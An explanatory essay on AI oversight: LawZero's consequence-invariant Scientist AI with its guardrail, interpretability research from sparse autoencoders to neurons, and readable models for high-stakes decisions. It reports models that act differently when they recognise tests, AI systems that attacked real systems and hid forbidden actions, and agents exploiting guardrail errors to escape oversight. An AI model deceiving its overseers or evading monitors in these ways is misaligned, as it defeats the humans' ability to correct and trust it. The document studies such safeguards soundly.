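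Before training Q, LawZero intends to sort the raw material through a process called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a particular source said at a particular time. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while Q would learn more about the people who make them.

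Q must still determine which claims are true. Whenever a record shows someone asserting X, the Explainer must therefore include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect such hypotheses to prevail because one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what hundreds of chemists wrote, whereas a model without that fact has to account for each remark separately. Users then phrase questions in the form reserved for facts, and they should get an estimate of what is true rather than a guess at what a person would say.

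The training objective, J, measures how far Q is from the posterior and reaches zero only when the two match. The main constraint on training, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is that developers may not reward, rank or select a version of Q because of the effects its answers have, would have or ought to have. This rules out training on users' approval and, less obviously, releasing several versions and keeping the one that turned out most accurate. Developers may record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run. Q can answer questions about the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing those effects.

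The Scaffold, a layer of ordinary code outside Q that people can audit, carries out all actions. It runs searches, calls tools and decides whether to release an answer. Before releasing one, it has Q estimate the probability of a harm specified by the designers, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a specified harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction". LawZero wants to use the same check as a guardrail on other companies' agents.

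### A forecast that affects its own outcome

Yudkowsky worried about gloomy forecasts that come true because people believe them. An invented example shows how Scientist AI would deal with this. A forecaster publishes the probability q that a bank will fail this month. If q is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If q is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. So a published forecast of either 10% or 99% would be correct.

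Suppose developers train the forecaster in the ordinary way, by publishing its forecasts, waiting for the results and rewarding a low squared error. A correct forecast of probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Although no one asked for a forecaster that ruins banks, training would strengthen the 99% forecast, which does so, because near-certain ruin is easier to predict than probable survival.

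Under LawZero's objective, the fate of the bank never reaches the training process. Q learns from fixed records to answer hypothetical questions: how likely is failure if the Scaffold publishes 10%, and how likely if it publishes 99%? The right answers are 10% and 99%, and Q needs to give both to match the posterior. In simplified notation, a forecast is fit to publish if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

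where "do" means that the Scaffold sets the published figure to q. Both figures pass, so the Scaffold has to choose between them by written criteria, and it may choose the one with less predicted harm. The guardrail would lead to the same choice. It measures changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the bank would have a 10% chance of failing without any forecast, publishing 10% changes nothing. Publishing 99% moves the odds of failure from 1 to 9 up to 99 to 1, an 891-fold increase, or about 6.8 in log-odds. A threshold of 1 would block it.

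This removes the incentive from the model, but someone then has to write a policy for choosing between forecasts. At LawZero, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to pick the safer forecast, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast about the future. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also locates the ambiguity in the Scaffold and offers a tie-break that leaves no discretion. The hypothetical answers also have to be right, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. For example, records of past bank runs seldom show what would have happened after a different forecast.

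Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior's probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ, so its answers do not depend on how equivalent futures are labeled. They prove that the exact posterior has this property and require the training process to treat a predictor and its reshuffled version the same way.

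In their example, a number drifts left or right along a line, and the published forecast partly determines each step. An invariant predictor cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because any pull to the right at one position must come with an equal pull to the left at the mirror position. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Real outcomes rarely have mirror images. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, differ in far more than their labels, so the definition constrains a predictor less in that case than in the example of the line. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries the questions can express, which they do not analyse.

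### Why serious harm would take coordination

A real Predictor will never match the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous approximation. They choose a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if the whole system, with its guardrail on, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers.

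Harms of this kind usually take many steps, and the guardrail consults Q at each one. For the harm to get through, Q has to understate the risk repeatedly while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to survive training. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users before they were all severely harmed. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues use this calculation to illustrate the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

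The objective penalises every understated risk, because J is lowest at the posterior. The design also requires safety questions to make up a minimum share of training. But the penalty can be very small. Suppose the posterior risk is 20% and Q gives 0.1% on just one training question in 100,000. If the penalty is squared error, this adds about 0.0000004 to the average. A Predictor that was off by one percentage point on every question would add 0.0001, about 250 times as much. The objective discourages dishonesty but doesn't rule it out, so the safety case also depends on dangerous Predictors being rare.

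To make that precise, the paper sorts Predictors into bands with nearly equal values of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be a factor that limits how much training can raise that share within any band. The main theorem states that at every step of training

the probability that Q is dangerous ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the initial share in each band is at most R, and training multiplies that share by at most C. The share after training is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so is the average over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

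The theorem does not supply values for R and C, and all the difficulty lies there. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because dangerous Predictors need so many matching errors. They expect C to be modest because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harmful Predictors. They also give a fallback argument that needs neither number. As computing power increases, Q approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe in the limit if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

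That condition is a further assumption, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Developers would have to show for each deployment that risks do not accumulate in this way.

The argument covers only dangers that arise in the Predictor itself. It leaves out misuse of an honest Predictor, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents that developers build on top. It also leaves out hostile prompts, interactions between several Predictors, and the possibility of someone choosing the prior or the data to steer the results. On misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues accept that LawZero would have to restrict access. They think a public version might be safe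 if users could ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents behave, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

### Hidden goals, cost and the step to action

Critics doubt that an honest objective is enough to prevent a network from developing goals. Training might produce an internal process with an aim that was never rewarded, and the network might still give good answers until the stakes were high. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to either appear in the Explainer's readable reasoning or distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, and they argue that such coordinated distortion is rare. They concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words.

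The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is weaker than the chatbot example suggests, because one cause can produce thousands of errors. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 learned to treat any warm and encouraging reply as safe. It might approve all 10,000 harmful replies, and the share of dangerous Predictors would then be about 10^−3. Such a Predictor would meet the paper's definition of dangerous despite having no goal. The paper acknowledges the problem in general terms in an appendix. Dangerous Predictors can be far more common if Predictors often vary in ways that produce harmful errors, and whether they do is an empirical question.

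A subtler worry is that Q might come to attribute its data to a hidden malicious agent and then make the predictions that agent would want. Bengio and colleagues answer that an honest posterior containing such an agent would also predict the harm the agent would do, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is a good answer for the exact posterior, but whether it holds for an approximation again depends on how the errors are distributed.

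Other critics doubt that a predictor can oversee a stronger system. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which discusses LawZero's original proposal, contains theorems implying that a Scientist AI cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. The paper adds that if the filter is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Fornasiere and colleagues defend a division of labour in which a powerful, untrusted system makes proposals and a more limited, trustworthy one checks them. This works well for mathematical proofs, which are often much easier to check than to find. It is less convincing for a large software update, because predicting the update's effects over the next year may be harder than writing it.

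The resources needed to build the design are also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train the Predictor from scratch. They argue that the same network types, data and computing power should yield comparable abilities, because contextualization adds information to ordinary text without removing any, but they say they have not verified this empirically.

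Some critics add that science depends on experiments, and that a system that learns only from records will confuse correlation with cause. The Predictor has more than correlations to work with, because the records include experiments that people have run and its causal models must be consistent with the order of events. But when two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and does nothing to find out which is right. The Scaffold or a human scientist would have to propose an experiment that could decide between them. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, though a rival system that designs and runs its own experiments could be faster.

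The most important criticism for LawZero's own plans is that once the Predictor guides actions, an agent can exploit its errors, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in every 10,000 harmful plans. If its errors are independent, an agent that keeps submitting different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting one approved within 10,000 attempts. Bengio and colleagues reply that developers can use cautious thresholds, abstain when Q is uncertain, and keep the system's goals in code that anyone can audit. The last safeguard does not apply when the Scaffold consults an untrusted agentic model, because that model's goals are hidden in its weights. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may then be an agent. *AI Safety* (2026), which is sympathetic to the design, recommends surrounding the Predictor with independent verification and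 operational controls.

Developers could also lose consequence invariance accidentally. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own interactions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. Ordinary business decisions could have a similar effect. If a company trained five Predictors by the approved method and kept the one whose customers renewed their contracts most often, it would be selecting for the effects of the answers, and inspecting the code for each training run would not reveal the problem.

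### What an inspector could check

No published experiment tests the Predictor. The July 2026 paper contains only theory, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's *Research* describes one experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. While a model read a text, the researchers disturbed its internal activations at one sentence by switching some off (dropout) or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the change, often with perfect accuracy. With a few examples, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. Developers sometimes use dropout in training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This makes the worry about systems that behave well only during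 training more plausible, but the experiment did not test whether LawZero's method would prevent such behavior.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests for a future Predictor. Researchers could compare its answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and check that its answers stay consistent when the wording or language changes. They could search for dangerous Predictors among many independently trained networks with similar values of J. They could also test whether measurements available during training, such as gradient size, predict which networks are dangerous. If so, training might concentrate on the dangerous networks by accident, and C could be large. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with LawZero's objective, which would take less compute than training from scratch and could provide early evidence.

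With full access to a prototype, an outside regulator could already check some of the requirements. Inspectors could read the Scaffold's code to see which harms and thresholds it uses, check the labels on a random sample of the training records, and search the training code for rewards based on outcomes. To catch a company that trains several Predictors and keeps the most popular one, they would need a record of every version it trained and its reasons for choosing one. Tests of the finished model could not replace these documents, because Bengio and colleagues say that its outward behaviour will hardly show whether training was consequence-invariant. They have also yet to work out exactly how their mathematical definition relates to the ban on rewarding outcomes, so confirming that a company followed the ban would not establish that its training met the definition.

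Other assumptions can be tested only on a system trained at scale: that Q learns facts from a mass of attributed claims, that its risk estimates are close enough to the posterior to rely on, and that it can compete with ordinary models. Even a successful Predictor would not show how large R is, because R describes random networks that happen to score as well as a trained one, and these are too rare to sample by drawing networks at random. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics, but says that these can refute a claim that R is small and cannot certify it on their own.

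A law that required consequence-invariant training today would forbid developers to train models on human ratings or task success, the methods behind current chatbots and agents. Nobody has yet shown that the alternative works. Canada and Germany have paid for research instead. In February 2026 they named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that they followed in September with up to C$300 million, part of which will establish an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. Paul David advised governments to buy information this way while keeping the choice of technology open. If the Predictor fails, the two governments will lose the money, but they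 will not have made any developer give up a design that worked.

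## The attempt to reverse-engineer large models

LawZero must train a new kind of model before anyone can tell whether its design works. Other researchers try to reverse-engineer ordinary neural networks. If they succeeded, a regulator might not need to rank designs, because inspectors could look inside whatever developers had built. People who expect this often say that interpretability will "scale", but they mean different things. The word can mean that a method still runs on a larger model, that it explains a larger share of what models do, or, most ambitiously, that it could let an inspector show that a large model lacks something harmful, such as a hidden goal. Someone deciding whether to permit a model cares most about the third, and a method can run on the largest models without providing any evidence that they lack anything harmful.

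### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron in a layer computes one number, called its activation. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

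The leading explanation was superposition. A network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent can give each concept a pattern across several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. For example, the first neuron at half strength and the second at zero means "dog", while the first at full strength and the second at half means "apple". "Dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple", but this rarely matters if few concepts occur at once. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a tiny network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, and it packed them together in this way when each feature was rare.

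A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. It takes the activity of one layer, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original activity by adding up the patterns of the active features. In a simple version, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i (never negative), dᵢ is its pattern (a list of numbers with length 1) and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets how heavily.

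Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features: French text, with the pattern (1, 0); legal text, with (0, 1); and the Golden Gate Bridge, with (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both French and the bridge, so its activity alone doesn't show which is present. If the layer's activity is (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as 3 units of French plus 4 of legal text, or as 5 units of bridge. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the bridge. Setting the bridge to 4.95 lowers the total to 0.4975, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so the method builds in some error even when an exact reconstruction is possible.

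The formula also leaves out what the model does next with the activity. Even if the text was a French contract, the autoencoder would report a bridge. Researchers who use the method are betting that the description with the fewest active features is usually the one the model uses.

### Anthropic's feature studies

Anthropic tried the method in 2023 on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. That October, it announced that its researchers had split the layer into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The company thought the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science.

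In May 2024 the company's researchers repeated the exercise with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers turned it up far beyond its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in computer code, to flattery and to deception. The study showed that the method could run on a commercial model.

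The study was less conclusive about how much of the model the features explained. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. This percentage measures how closely activity rebuilt from the features matches the original, and the model's behaviour may depend on the part that is missing. The study also covered only one of the model's many layers.

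The researchers also reported evidence that their method could not show what a model lacked. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them. An inspector who relied on the list of features would have wrongly concluded that the model did not know the others. The researchers expected that finding every feature with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training the model had. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher who had worked on the same technique objected that nobody had shown it could find a particular feature chosen in advance, or every feature in a subdomain such as safety. A regulator with a list of dangers to check would need it to do both.

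### Features against simpler tools

At first, developers of sparse autoencoders mostly measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal activity with a given number of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving these scores, then tested whether the features helped with a practical task. The task was to use the activity inside Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, to recognise when a user meant harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

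The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected features to do well on these prompts because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

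Instead, a linear probe, which gives each number in the layer's activity a weight and adds up the results, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe that used only the rebuilt activity also did worse than one that used the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information about harmful intent. Features did help the team spot accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, but simpler methods may work equally well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found this when it compared features with other ways of spotting such differences and low-quality data.

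Later work gave a more general reason to distrust the rebuilding scores than one task on one small model, which could be a poor test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Sparse autoencoders also find features that look meaningful in untrained networks with random weights, so training cannot have put them there. A high rebuilding score therefore does not show that the model uses the features.

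Researchers who looked for unexpected things had better results. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are strong at discovering unknown concepts but weak at acting on known ones. Anthropic uses them this way to investigate worrying transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the work as laborious because even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. They got more useful summaries by averaging the activity over each conversation turn before looking for features. When a model answered a number puzzle wrongly, the ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. However, the averaged features were less reliable for identifying which turn they came from, at 74% against 95% for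 ordinary features.

### The target for 2027 and the change at Google DeepMind

A month after the Google DeepMind results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a much more ambitious goal. He argued in an April 2025 essay that people should understand AI models before they became overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a precise medical scan, and he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Even a scan that met this target would not show that a model had no problems left.

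In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main aim. They granted that sparse autoencoders had run on frontier models without anything breaking. But the error in the autoencoders' reconstructions of model activity showed no sign of going away, and models increasingly worked through long sequences of steps and calls to other software, which made the process researchers had to explain much more complicated. Also, when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment may not show what that part normally does. The team did not rule out that more time and money would overcome these problems.

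Nanda's favourite example of the alternative came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on the company's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without anything close to a full understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders had not worked better than this simple subtraction. Nanda (2025) told an audience in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

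The example supports his advice about research. A regulator may also conclude from it that looking inside a model can overturn a reassuring test result. But the 8% figure doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the researchers had only partly removed its awareness of being tested.

### The dispute about neurons

In 2026 several researchers re-examined the assumption that had started the work on features. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used neurons to trace circuits, the chains of components that lead to a particular output.

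In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went much further. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he had helped to find an image-model circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently to be stored there for later use. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. When he retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

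For language models, he counts "poles" rather than neurons, because a neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction and each direction may have its own job. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, an automated project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas started with one idea and expanded from it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations an analyst includes.

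His colleagues provided firmer numbers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied an open mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. In a comparison with random text, a second model using only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Replacing the neuron's own activity with activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

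This is better evidence that people can describe neurons than anything available in 2023. But comparison with random text is an easy test, since most of that text has nothing to do with any given neuron. A description can pass while omitting an unusual cause of firing. The remaining 27% of the damage may also come from things neurons do that their descriptions leave out.

Work from the Anthropic Fellows Program supports part of the case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in an open model from Meta adds the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a question about the Gospels and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time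 or less. They identified these contributions with the J-lens, an imperfect tool. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had improved it a month earlier because very noisy data from some positions in a text could corrupt its averages.

The main published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needed on every token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, consistent with Goodfire's argument. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire also left one always-active group of neurons out of its count. With that group included, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, more than twice the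 original 7.8%.

These findings are compatible with Cammarata's. Each neuron may be easy to describe while the number that act together keeps growing. AI agents can write hundreds of thousands of descriptions cheaply, but the descriptions don't explain how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The number of unexplained neurons also grows with the size of the model. If nobody understood the roles of 3% of the 286,000 neurons, roughly the share Cammarata estimates for a different model, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be involved in processing every token.

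Goodfire has obtained similar results on models with trillions of parameters, so its methods run on models close to the largest size. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a friendly response, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot know whether the methods work on companies' private architectures, but expects that at least some do.

### Translating activity into text

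During 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to understand models fully. Anthropic describes one of its new methods, the natural language autoencoder, as training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. An investigator then gets sentences instead of thousands of feature activations.

Lindsey (2026) explained the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December. The team had long tried to break networks into interpretable components and describe how those components produced behaviour. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words.

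Two developments made the change urgent. First, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Lindsey sees an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Second, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had happened inside the models during these incidents. Even an incomplete explanation can be enough for this purpose. For example, if internal activity before a break-in shows that the model mistook a real company's server for part of an exercise, the developer knows what to fix.

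A monitor can be worth running even if it misses some cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 100 involves hidden misbehaviour and a monitor catches 90% of these without false alarms. In a million conversations, it would catch about 9,000 cases and miss about 1,000. A reader also cannot tell from a fluent translation what it has left out.

### Why absence is harder to show

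Researchers have now looked inside models and found harmful things that other checks had missed. One case is Sonnet 4.5's behaviour outside tests. Another comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped to show how. Neurons also helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

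A single finding of this kind can refute a developer's claim that a model is clean. To support the claim, an inspector would have to search everything that matters and know that the search would have found any problem. Researchers can test a search method on behaviours they planted, because they know what it should find, but a behaviour that arises by itself may look different inside the model. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when the model explicitly considers lying. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still fail to detect strategic deception.

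Measuring average error can also miss rare dangerous behavior. Suppose a group of neurons matters on only one token in a million, where it triggers a dangerous action. Removing it might raise the prediction error on that token by 10 units. If the model's average error is 2 units per token, the average would rise by 0.0005%, far too little to notice when researchers accept a rise of 2.9%. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. He still recommended a mixture of methods, each adding some confidence.

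Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, are pursuing an approach that might not need a complete list of features. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model's structure, even if no test has ever produced such a failure. Researchers would detect structure as it forms during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves across a described range of inputs. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure. Regulators would want such an estimate, but Winer presents the method as a hope and says several parts are still missing. It would also require describing in advance the inputs the model will meet, which is difficult for open-ended behaviour.

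### A rule written in 2024 or 2025

If a legislature impressed by the Golden Gate Bridge feature had required developers, from the summer of 2024, to understand a frontier model before releasing it, officials would have had to define "understand" as something they could check.

Regulators could have required each developer to train a sparse autoencoder on its model and publish the features. Large developers could have complied, since the method ran on commercial models. But they would have paid for a tool that Google DeepMind made a lower priority within a year, after a much cheaper one did better at recognising harmful requests. A law that named the tool would have kept engineers working on it even as evidence against it grew.

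A requirement to explain some percentage of the model would have failed in another way. The obvious measure in 2024 was explained variance, and a developer could have met a 65% threshold for at least one layer of one model. Korznikov and colleagues later showed that a developer can meet such a threshold while missing more than nine-tenths of the true features. Nobody had a measure of explained behaviour that officials could have used instead, and the 2026 dispute about how to count neurons suggests there is still no agreed one.

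If the rule had required proof that a model contained no tendency to deceive, no developer could have met it in 2024 or 2025, and none could in December 2026. Strict enforcement would have banned every large language model, while officials enforcing the rule loosely would have accepted a search of the model's features as proof. The missing London boroughs show that such a search can fail to find things the model knows.

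An official who read Anthropic's 2024 study closely could have foreseen this last problem, because the study reported both the boroughs and the computing a complete search would need. The official could not have learned from it that probes would beat features on a practical task, or that researchers would later find merit again in the neurons that features were meant to replace. Amodei, who had more reason than most to promote the field, advised against a mandate in his 2025 essay because it was not yet clear what a law should require of companies. He preferred to make them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would have covered autoencoders in 2024, the subtraction that exposed Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and the text translators of 2026 without amendment, though officials would still have had to decide how far to trust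 a clean result.

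## Models built to be readable

Some researchers think developers should stop building systems that can be understood only by reverse-engineering them, at least where a mistake could damage someone's health or deprive them of liberty. If readable systems worked as well as opaque ones, a legislature could require them, and inspectors could read a system before anyone used it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She objected to the growing practice of using black boxes and building a second model to explain them. The explanation can't match the black box perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. If it matches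 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and users don't know which cases those are.

An explanation may reproduce every output of a model yet rely on different information from the model itself. Rudin thought the news organisation ProPublica had overlooked this when it studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and said that the tool depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and the tool may have used those in a way the simple model could not capture.

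### Three rules for predicting rearrest

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin compared it with a model that a program called CORELS had produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
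- has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best list for these data in under a minute.

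A short model has practical advantages in a courtroom. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. A judge can also see what the short model leaves out. Neither the short model nor COMPAS includes the seriousness of the current charge, but Rudin suspected that many judges using COMPAS didn't know this.

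The two models are about equally accurate, but the comparison doesn't show that either is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail. Anyone reading the list can see that it classifies every man aged 18 to 20 as a likely reoffender and can object to that, but the objection still has to be argued and decided. COMPAS is also an odd example of a complicated model, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin concluded from its documentation that people could probably understand the model if the company published it. The example is therefore at least as strong an argument against secrecy as against complicated models.

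Rudin made her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data, which she described as tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. She had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though her experience was in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

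Her argument does not apply directly to general-purpose language models. A court asks the same question about every defendant and can check the answer within two years. A chatbot's users ask for anything from a poem to a software repair, so there is no single error rate for comparing a readable model with an opaque one. Text also does not come with ready-made columns, as a table does. The word "charge" may refer to a crime, a battery or a bill, and the model has to learn the difference. Rudin thought developers could build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she also held that interpretability has no all-purpose definition.

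### Whether people catch more mistakes

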